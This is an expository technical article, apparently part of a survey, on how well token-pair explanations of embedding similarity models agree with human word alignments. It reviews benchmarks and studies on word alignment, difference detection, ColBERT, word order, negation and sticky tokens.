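Word alignments come from translation research, where annotators link the corresponding words in a sentence and its translation. *XL-WA* (Martelli, Bejgu and colleagues, 2023) provides such links between English and 14 other languages, made on Wikipedia sentences by professional annotators working in their native languages.

In one example, "plenary session" corresponds to the single Spanish word "pleno", so both English words link to it. "1994" links to both words of "de 1994". The example has 14 links in all, and a rule that allows each word only one partner could find at most 12. When new annotators re-annotated about 50 sentence pairs each for Danish and Italian, their agreement with the first annotators was 0.94 for Danish and 0.89 for Italian, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

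Two sentences in the same language rarely mean exactly the same thing, so their matches come in degrees. Agirre, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2016), in *SemEval-2016 Task 2*, released the interpretable STS dataset, with about 2,900 pairs of headlines, image captions and student answers. Annotators divided each sentence into chunks, linked the chunks from the clearest correspondence to the weakest, and gave each link a score from 1 to 5 and a type. This is their annotation of two headlines about deadly road accidents in Pakistan, with the chunks in their original order:

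| First headline | Second headline | Score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 4 | similar |
| killed | killed | 5 | equivalent |
| in bus accident | in road accident | 4 | first is more specific |
| in Pakistan | in NW Pakistan | 4 | first is more general |

The other types are "opposite", "related" and "no partner", which counts as a score of 0. A cosine can stand in for the score but not for the type. A reader who sees 12–10 listed at 0.9 can't tell from the list that this pair is also the main disagreement between the headlines. Dedicated systems struggled with types too. Given the correct chunks, the best system in the competition reached an F1 of 0.64 for links with the right type and score, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that linked identical words.

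### Word pairs from attributions

Opitz and colleagues tested XPLAINSIM on ten of the XL-WA language pairs, with about 200 test sentences for each. They computed token-pair attributions for five multilingual models and reduced each matrix to a list of pairs with MaxAlign (mutual best matches) or FlowAlign (optimal transport with a threshold). They then compared these lists with the human links. Precision is the share of the program's links that people also made, and recall is the share of people's links that the program found.

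| Model | MaxAlign precision | MaxAlign recall | MaxAlign F1 | FlowAlign precision | FlowAlign recall | FlowAlign F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.527 | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.520 | 0.470 | 0.494 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.797 | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.636 | 0.578 | 0.606 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 0.799 | 0.371 | 0.507 | 0.662 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.775 | 0.477 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
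| Multilingual GTE | 0.779 | 0.444 | 0.566 | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.637 |

For the four models with similarity training, nearly four in five MaxAlign pairs match human links, but MaxAlign misses more than half of the human links. FlowAlign finds about 60% of the human links, and about two-thirds of its pairs are correct. XLM-R, a general-purpose model without similarity training, scores below the positional baseline with MaxAlign.

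FlowAlign helps the stronger models less. Opitz and colleagues take this as a sign that these models rely on a hidden word alignment. That conclusion seems too strong for these numbers, especially as the researchers tuned FlowAlign's threshold on other sentences from the same benchmark.

Ordinary word aligners score higher. Martelli and colleagues tested two older statistical ones, GIZA++ and FastAlign, which learn from half a million translated sentences per language. Averaged over the same ten language pairs, their F1 scores are 0.70 and 0.69, and a neural aligner called MultiMirror reaches 0.86. The embedding models' 0.64 is respectable given that they never saw a word alignment in training, but a reader of the list would still find one pair in three wrong.

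### Word pairs from token vectors

The XPLAINSIM pairs come from attributions, so these results don't show how well matching the most similar last-layer vectors agrees with the way people match words. Word-alignment research has tested token vectors directly, though mostly from earlier layers. Using layer 8 vectors from multilingual BERT and XLM-R, Jalili Sabet and colleagues beat strong statistical aligners on Czech, German, Persian and Hindi, and roughly equalled them on French and Romanian.

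In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) applied mutual matching to newer models, choosing the best layer for each language pair. On single sentences in five language pairs, the average F1 was 0.78 for LaBSE (a model trained on translations), 0.70 for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding and 0.69 for XLM-R large.

For XLM-R, mutual matching gives 0.69 with token vectors but only 0.114 with attributions of the similarity score. The two studies used different sentences and different sizes of the model, and FlowAlign got 0.494 from the same attributions, so the true gap is uncertain. Still, XLM-R never learned to compare pooled vectors, so its token vectors may plausibly hold word correspondences that its similarity score hardly uses. If so, a list of best matches would make the score look much more sensible than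 it is.

Longer texts have more chances for stray matches. When Wastl and colleagues compared whole documents, they found false links between repeated names, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation. The choice of layer also mattered more, and the best layer sometimes scored more than 25 F1 points higher than the last layer.

Their remedy, CTFAlign, first divides the similarity matrix into four large blocks and averages the similarities in each. It keeps the blocks that match best, along with their neighbours, then halves the block size and repeats until the blocks are single tokens. This prevents a name in the first paragraph from matching the same name ten paragraphs later. On average over three models, CTFAlign lowered the alignment error rate from 0.412 to 0.326, where 0 is perfect.

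### Finding differences through missing matches

Best matching can also be turned round to find differences. If no token of text B is close to a token of text A, the two texts probably differ there. Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, define the difference score of token i as:

diff(aᵢ) = 1 − maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

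In the toy example, "quietly" scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the other four words score 0.2, so "quietly" stands out as the word without a real counterpart.

To test the idea, Vamvas and Sennrich converted interpretable STS into labels for single words. A word's label is 1 minus one-fifth of its chunk's similarity score, so words in equivalent chunks get 0 and words without a partner get 1. The researchers made an exception for opposites, which they relabelled as complete differences. The original annotators had given "higher" and "lower", for example, a similarity of 4 because opposites are closely related.

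They compared best matching with two other methods, deletion and masking. Deletion removes one token's vector from its text's average and measures how much the cosine between the two texts' averages changes. Masking hides a word and tests whether including the other text improves a language model's prediction of it. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the human labels, multiplied by 100.

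| Method | English sentence pairs | Reordered five-sentence documents | The same, across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match, XLM-R, last layer | 51.6 | 45.9 | 17.1 |
| Best match, XLM-R, layer 8 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 28.7 |
| Best match, XLM-R after similarity training | 64.4 | 56.9 | 33.5 |
| Deletion, XLM-R after similarity training | 29.6 | 25.8 | 4.0 |
| Masking, XLM-R | 51.2 | 49.7 | 24.9 |

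The deletion result matters most for explanations. XLM-R was trained for similarity by comparing averages of token vectors, so deletion measures an effect on the model's score, while best matching doesn't use that score. Yet best matching agrees with people far better. Encoding each shortened sentence from scratch raised deletion to 42.4 on sentence pairs, still well below best matching's 64.4. Choosing between the methods by their agreement with people therefore favors the one further from the model's computation. That was the right choice for Vamvas and Sennrich, who wanted to find differences in meaning, not explain a score.

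Some differences in meaning can't be traced to a particular word. In "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", every word has an identical counterpart, so the cosines between matched words could fall below 1 only because the vectors also encode context. Vamvas and Sennrich point out that it's also unclear which words a person should mark as different.

### Real documents

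The documents in that test were made by joining unrelated sentences. For *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) collected 224 real documents from Swiss government websites, each in English, German, French and Italian. The versions should have the same content but often don't. One German page, for instance, has a paragraph about locating emergency calls that the English page lacks. Annotators compared the English version with each of the others and scored every difference from 1 (an unimportant detail) to 5 (completely dissimilar).

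The table again shows rank correlations times 100.

| Comparison with human labels | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second annotator, on 25 documents | 56.1 | 43.6 | 65.1 |
| Best match, LaBSE | 20.6 | 8.2 | 25.6 |
| Best match, Qwen3-Embedding 4B, last layer | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o with three examples | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
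| Best match, Qwen3-Embedding 4B, layer 20 | 28.6 | 15.6 | 31.8 |
| The same with CTFAlign | 33.0 | 18.9 | 35.3 |

People don't agree closely on this task either, partly because one annotator may mark a single word where another marks the whole phrase. Best matching still does much worse than people. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 81.6 for English and German on the artificial documents, so success on those is weak evidence of success on real ones. Both GPT models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

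The last two rows come from the 2026 paper on CTFAlign, which used separate development and test documents, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. On the development documents, Wastl and colleagues raised the German result from 18.6 to 28.6 just by using layer 20 instead of the last layer. But Qwen3-Embedding computes its score from the last layer, so the gain came from using different vectors from the ones that produce the score.

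### Dissimilar spans

In *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) built a simpler test from 1,000 pairs of English sentences. A language model rewrote one or more phrases in each sentence, and people labelled each rewritten phrase as equivalent or different. In one pair, "restored" became "destroyed" (different) and "1980s" became "eighties" (equivalent).

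Three of the methods they tested explain an embedding model's similarity score. LIME and SHAP, two standard attribution methods, hide words and measure how the score changes. The team's own method replaces words in one sentence with words from the other and measures how much the score rises. If replacing "the car rides" with "the bird flies" raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0, the 0.4 gain counts towards marking each replaced word as different.

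| Method | F1, all pairs | F1, pairs with a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with four examples | 0.750 | 0.640 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the task | 0.690 | 0.574 |
| Replacement, large Google embedding model | 0.547 | 0.459 |
| Replacement, small MPNet model | 0.469 | 0.423 |
| LIME, small MPNet model | 0.463 | 0.223 |
| SHAP, small MiniLM model | 0.366 | 0.131 |
| Mark nothing | 0.429 | 0.000 |
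| Mark every word missing from the other sentence | 0.311 | 0.542 |

Where a difference exists, marking every new word beats all the methods that explain an embedding model. These methods may still explain the models correctly. Lozano and colleagues note that the marked words can only be as good as the model's sensitivity to differences, and conclude that embedding models generally react too little to small changes. The comparison did not include plain best matching.

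The marked differences were still useful. When the team counted two sentences as paraphrases only if their similarity was high and the replacement method marked no differences, accuracy on a paraphrase test rose from 72.0% to 80.8% with one small model and from 79.5% to 86.8% with another.

### What agreement with people shows

A score against human labels depends both on how accurately the explanation reflects the model and on how closely the model works like a person. Suppose a model gives "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop closes at nine" a similarity of 0.95 because it treats "opens" and "closes" as nearly the same word. A faithful explanation has to show those two words as a strong match. If the human labels call them different, the match counts as an error, even though a developer needs to know about it. An explanation that marked the words as different would agree with the labels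 but hide the reason for the high similarity.

The opposite failure, in which the pairs match human judgment but don't reflect how the model computes its score, is harder to notice. The bank–branch list for Qwen3-Embedding would agree perfectly with a human annotator's, although the model's score doesn't use the vectors that produced the list. Human ratings of explanations, such as those for BTI, can miss this failure too.

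The human labels also depend on the question being asked. Interpretable STS treats "a woman" and "a man" as similar, while Lozano and colleagues treat them as different, so they could use only 109 of its sentence pairs. The same explanation could therefore be right under one set of labels and wrong under the other.

None of this matters if the aim is to find differences and there is no score to explain. People's judgement is the right standard for a tool that helps translators check their work. In German translations of English documents, best matching with CTFAlign gave an omission a higher difference score than other text about 87% of the time.

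Human word matches could help test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The test would compare sentence pairs that the model scores much as people do with pairs that it scores very differently. A faithful explanation should agree with the human matches less often in the second group, because something in the model's comparison has gone wrong there. If agreement were equally high in both groups, the explanation would probably be describing the sentences and not the model. Interpretable STS would suit this test because its sentences come from datasets in which people also rated overall similarity.

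## What do token pairs show, and fail to show, about how models judge similarity?

Token pairs collected from many sentences show that similarity models rely heavily on shared nouns and repeated words. They reveal much less about how models handle word order, negation and quantity, because a change in any of these can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all of its pairs unchanged.

### Nouns and repeated words

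Vasileiou and Eberle ran BiLRP, which traces a similarity score back to pairs of input tokens, on all 1,379 sentence pairs in the STS-B test set. They labelled each token with its part of speech and added up the contributions for each combination, such as noun–noun or noun–verb. The table also gives each model's rank correlation with human similarity ratings, times 100.

| Model | Correlation with people | Largest positive contributions |
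|---|---|---|
| BERT, [CLS] pooling | 20.3 | noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–[SEP] |
| BERT, mean pooling | 47.3 | [SEP]–[SEP], noun–noun, noun–verb |
| Sentence-BERT | 84.7 | noun–noun, noun–[SEP], noun–verb |

In Sentence-BERT, the only one of the three models trained for similarity, verb–verb and noun–adjective pairs also contributed considerably. The [SEP]–[SEP] pair contributed much less than in mean-pooled BERT, which is an improvement because every text ends in [SEP] regardless of its topic.

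These totals tend to be higher for common parts of speech because they form more pairs. Two sentences that each contain four nouns and one verb have 16 noun–noun pairs but only one verb–verb pair. When Vasileiou and Eberle averaged the contributions per pair instead, rare combinations ranked highest, such as "yes–yes" and "no–no" in Sentence-BERT. So nouns contribute heavily to the totals partly because sentences contain many of them.

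Other work suggests the preference is real, though. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, found that these models treat two sentences as more similar when they have the same nouns than when they have the same predicate. The older *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) seems to disagree, since it found that the [CLS] vector of BERT without similarity training reflects the verb more than any other content word. But it used artificial sentences with a fixed structure and compared individual words, so nouns had no advantage from being numerous.

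A preference for nouns isn't necessarily a fault, because people have it too. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021), related nouns affected human ratings of relatedness far more than any other part of speech, probably because shared nouns indicate a shared topic. Related verbs had about as little effect as pronouns.

### Biomedical and multilingual texts

A shared topic is a poor guide to similarity when all the texts are on the same topic. Vasileiou and Eberle also examined 100 pairs of biomedical sentences. In the pairs that the models rated most similar, BERT and Sentence-BERT relied mainly on identical words or variants, such as "leukemia–leukemia" and "cancer–cancers". All the models they compared were more accurate on similar sentences than on dissimilar ones. Relying on word matches would produce this pattern, because two sentences about cancer can share most of their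 terms but report opposite findings.

The third model, SGPT, had different top pairs, including "miR-126" (a molecule that regulates genes) with "reports", and "regulated" with "of". Vasileiou and Eberle take these pairs as a sign that SGPT handles specialised vocabulary better. Its correlation with expert ratings was slightly higher than Sentence-BERT's (69.6 against 66.7), but it is hard to see how "regulated" relates to "of", and five top pairs are too few to establish what strategy the model uses.

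The multilingual test used models without similarity training. Correlations with human ratings were 47 to 59 when both sentences were in the same language and 25 to 36 when the languages differed. In one example, multilingual BERT relied on "eating–eating" for the English version of a sentence pair and more on "eine–eine" ("a–a") for the German version. Noun–noun and verb–verb matches contributed less in English–German pairs than in English pairs, which suggests the model often failed to connect a word with its translation. Other examples include matches between "two" and "three" and between "train" and "waiting".

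### Stop words in a search model

Search models trained on real queries seem to give little weight to stop words (common function words). Opitz and colleagues used XPLAINSIM to examine a small single-vector model trained on MS MARCO, the Bing query collection. For each query and its relevant passage, they computed token-pair attributions with integrated Jacobians and summed them for each passage word. For stop words, 97.6% of the sums were within 0.05 of zero. For content words, the sums ranged from −0.46 to 1.70.

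Opitz and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to ignore stop words. This is plausible, but a sum can also be near zero because a gain of 0.3 from one query word cancels a loss of 0.3 from another. Many content words also had sums near zero, so the 97.6% figure for stop words would be more informative beside the same figure for content words. The list of stop words, taken from the language-processing library NLTK, includes "no" and "not". If their sums are also near zero, the model is ignoring words that can reverse the answer, but the combined figure doesn't show the sums for individual words.

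At least one search model treats function words differently. Abdallah and colleagues trained weights for a late-interaction model in 2026, and these were highest for words such as "What" and "to".

### Inside ColBERT

ColBERT is easier to analyse because its score is a sum of best matches. In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) studied a version without the query padding, using 400 queries with up to 1,000 candidate passages each. To measure a query word's importance, they removed its matches from the sum and compared the new ranking with the old one. A correlation close to 1 between the rankings means the word hardly mattered.

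Rare words tended to matter more, although ColBERT has no explicit weights for rarity. The correlation between a word's rarity and this measure was −0.4. But for the query "the symptoms of shingles", removing "shingles" gave 0.88 and removing "of" gave 0.93, a small gap for words of such different importance. In the passages, "of" mostly matched "shingles", so removing the matches of the query word "shingles" left a second signal for the same word in the sum. Someone reading the list of token pairs would probably dismiss of–shingles as a mistake and miss that it serves as a backup.

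Formal and colleagues also measured how much a query word's similarity dropped when its best match was a different word. The drop was larger for rarer words, with a correlation of 0.667. In the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the drop was 0.11 for "of" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". Rare words score higher partly because they are more often split into several tokens, whose drops are added together. However, BERT showed the same pattern before it was trained for search, and that training strengthened the pattern for the rarest words.

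Their explanation is that a rare word's vector points in nearly the same direction in every text, while a common word's vector depends mostly on its context. In "when did family feud come out?", a question about a TV show, "come" matched words that weren't in the query 97% of the time, including "july" and "released". "Come" and "july" seem unrelated on their own, but matching them makes sense for a question about a release date.

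*An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) likewise reports that ColBERT, which dates from 2020, gives more weight to important words and exact matches and less to stop words, much like traditional keyword search.

### Who bit whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so the best matches are likely to be dog–dog, bit–bit and man–man. Neither a sum of best matches nor a mean depends on the order of the vectors, so word order can affect the score only by changing the vectors themselves.

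Even if the vectors do record who bit whom, the pairs may stay the same. Suppose the first two numbers of each vector identify the word and the third identifies its role, positive for the biter and negative for the bitten:

- dog as biter (1, 0, 0.3)
- dog as bitten (1, 0, −0.3)
- man as biter (0, 1, 0.3)
- man as bitten (0, 1, −0.3)

The vector for the biting dog has a cosine of 0.83 with the bitten dog and 0.08 with the biting man, so "dog" still matches "dog". It would match "man" instead if the role number were larger than 0.71.

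The average best match is therefore 0.83, which suggests that the model distinguishes the two sentences, but with mean pooling it doesn't. If we leave out "the" and "bit", both sentences have the mean (0.5, 0.5, 0) because the role numbers cancel, so the similarity score is exactly 1. A late-interaction model's score would fall to 0.83, but the list of token pairs wouldn't show that the swapped roles caused the drop.

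Real models record grammatical roles to some extent. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tested whether these roles could be read from the token vectors of BERT and GPT-2. The early layers mostly reflected the words themselves. In later layers, word order was crucial for sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", where the words' meanings suggest the wrong roles.

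The similarity score may still depend little on this information. Nikolaev and Padó found the exact roles of the nouns "largely irrelevant" to similarity in sentence transformers. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that adding the vectors of "red" and "ball" predicts the vector of "red ball" almost as well as the best method it tested. Addition gives the same result in either order. But the phrases in that test were very short, and none contained two nouns that could swap roles.

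Role swaps are easy to produce in bulk. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changes one thing in the graph and turns the graph back into a sentence. A role swap changes "The snake bites the tiger" to "The tiger bites the snake". The method can also add a negation, replace a word with its opposite or a more general term, or remove a detail. Two annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed almost every time that the meaning had changed.

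A good embedding model should score "The snake bites the tiger" as more similar to "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" than to "The tiger bites the snake". A list of the best token matches would suggest the reverse, because the first sentence shares all its words with the role-swapped sentence but only "tiger" with the paraphrase.

### Negation and quantity

Negation usually adds a word. If we start from "The food was good" and match it against "The food was not good", "not" can be missing from the list of pairs, like "quietly" in the toy example. If we start from the second sentence, "not" has to match something, perhaps "was", and the pair looks like a harmless weak match. Changing a quantity keeps the word count the same and produces a pair like "two–three", which can have a high cosine similarity because both words are numbers.

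Similarity scores can also miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". The SONAR model gave them a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

*NevIR* (Weller and colleagues, 2023) tests negation systematically. Each item pairs two documents that differ only in a negation with two queries, one for each document. A model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing passes 25% of the time, but a model that ignores the negation always fails because it prefers the same document for both queries. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and added newer models.

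| Model | Type | Items passed |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | single-vector | 8.1% |
| ColBERTv2 | late-interaction | 12.8% |
| ColBERT | late-interaction | 19.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | single-vector | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | single-vector | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | language model that ranks both documents together | 77.3% |

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and people answer every item correctly. The two versions of ColBERT matter most for explanations because their pairs add up to the score. When they rank the wrong document first, the list of pairs accurately shows how they made the mistake, but it still looks convincing. Comparing the lists for the two documents is more useful, because subtracting the scores in one from those in the other shows which query words decided the ranking, even when both lists contain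 the same pairs.

Training on NevIR raised single-vector and late-interaction models to about 50% and a cross-encoder to about 75%. Only the cross-encoder also improved on a second dataset, which has queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" The other models had probably learned NevIR's patterns more than negation itself.

### Separating meaning from wording

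Tests of negation can also make models look worse than they are. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, while paraphrasing it may replace most of its words, so a paraphrase may score low because its wording changed. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated the effects of wording and meaning by using four variants of each of 20 sentences. Two variants kept the original meaning and two reversed it, and within each pair, one shared many words with the original and the other shared few.

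Each result for the nine encoder set-ups is the probability that a pair from one group has a higher cosine than a pair from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Pairs with more shared words scored higher almost every time (0.975 to 1.000). With word overlap held fixed, the probability that a pair with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with the opposite meaning ranged from 0.44, slightly below chance, to 0.815. When Frias compared only complete reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90.

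Embedding models vary widely in how much they respond to a reversal, and some barely do. The figures for individual models are uncertain because each group had only ten pairs per task. A list of matched words could look much the same for the best model and the worst.

Frias also tested one of the weaker encoders, from the company Nomic, on instructions with a single change. It did worse on changes of quantity or from "must" to "should" than on negation. For the first two, the altered instruction was closer to the original than a faithful rewrite was in 84% to 100% of comparisons, compared with about 56% for negation. Frias didn't hold word overlap fixed here, so much of this may be due to how little the wording changed.

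A model's vectors can encode negation even when its similarity score ignores it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the vector of "X" from the vector of "not X" in a model that matches images with text. The difference was about 31% as long as a normal embedding and pointed in a similar direction for different concepts. Ranking images by this difference alone placed images without the concept above images with it 70% of the time. The text vector contained the negation, but the model's ordinary comparison with the image made poor use of it.

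### Sticky tokens

Some tokens change the similarity of almost any two sentences, regardless of what the sentences mean. *Sticking to the Mean* calls a token sticky if inserting it repeatedly into one sentence moves the pair's similarity towards the average similarity between the model's token embeddings. This can raise or lower the score. A search of 40 embedding models, which inserted each candidate token eight times, found 868 sticky tokens.

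One sticky token is "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work". In the model sentence-t5-base, adding it repeatedly to one of two English sentences moved their similarity towards about 0.8, while adding "and" had much less effect. Inserting sticky tokens into a medical search benchmark cut the model's score from 28.6 to 13.7, while inserting ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. Some models were far more robust, such as UAE-Large-V1, whose score on a benchmark of scientific claims fell only from 73.9 to 72.6.

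The cause seems to lie in the attention layers. In the middle layers of sentence-t5-base, the other tokens often gave a sticky token an unusually large share of their attention, so it could influence every vector in the sentence. A list of best matches can hide this influence. If each word in the unchanged sentence is paired with its best match in the other sentence, "lucrarea" appears only if it is the best match for some word. Otherwise the list contains ordinary pairs with altered similarities, and the reader will attribute the change to those words. Removing the token and running the model again would reveal the effect.

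About 7% of the sticky tokens are special tokens, including [SEP] in several models. Many programs leave special tokens out of the list. The experiments added eight extra [SEP] tokens, so it is unclear whether the single [SEP] that every text already contains has a similar effect.

### Three claims about one pair

Suppose "leukemia–leukemia" ranks first in a list of token pairs for two sentences about a drug trial. A reader could take this as support for any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

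| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The vectors at the two positions were close. | The similarity matrix for that layer |
| The two words raised the score. | Token-pair attribution, checked by deleting or replacing the words |
| The model matches medical terms and ignores what the sentences say about them. | Controlled changes to many sentences, such as reversing the finding and keeping the terms |

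A token's best match shows only which token in the other text has the most similar vector. With a late-interaction model, it also shows that the two vectors contributed to the score. But other words helped form those vectors, so the match doesn't show how much the input words themselves contributed.

Attribution can also miss problems with how a model handles word order. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) studied sentiment classifiers that paid too little attention to where "not" stood in a sentence. Ordinary Shapley values, which measure the effect of hiding words, didn't reveal the problem, but a version that also measured the effect of reordering them did.

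The third claim is about sentences the model hasn't seen, so even a perfect explanation of one score can't establish it. Adding up attributions over a whole dataset can suggest a procedure to test. Based on their results, Vasileiou and Eberle described similarity as a "bag of interactions", mostly pairs of nouns and verbs. Taken literally, this description implies that swapping the dog and the man leaves the score unchanged, which fits Nikolaev and Padó's finding about roles. Tests of negation can't settle whether the description is right, because "not" is also a word and can be part of a pair.
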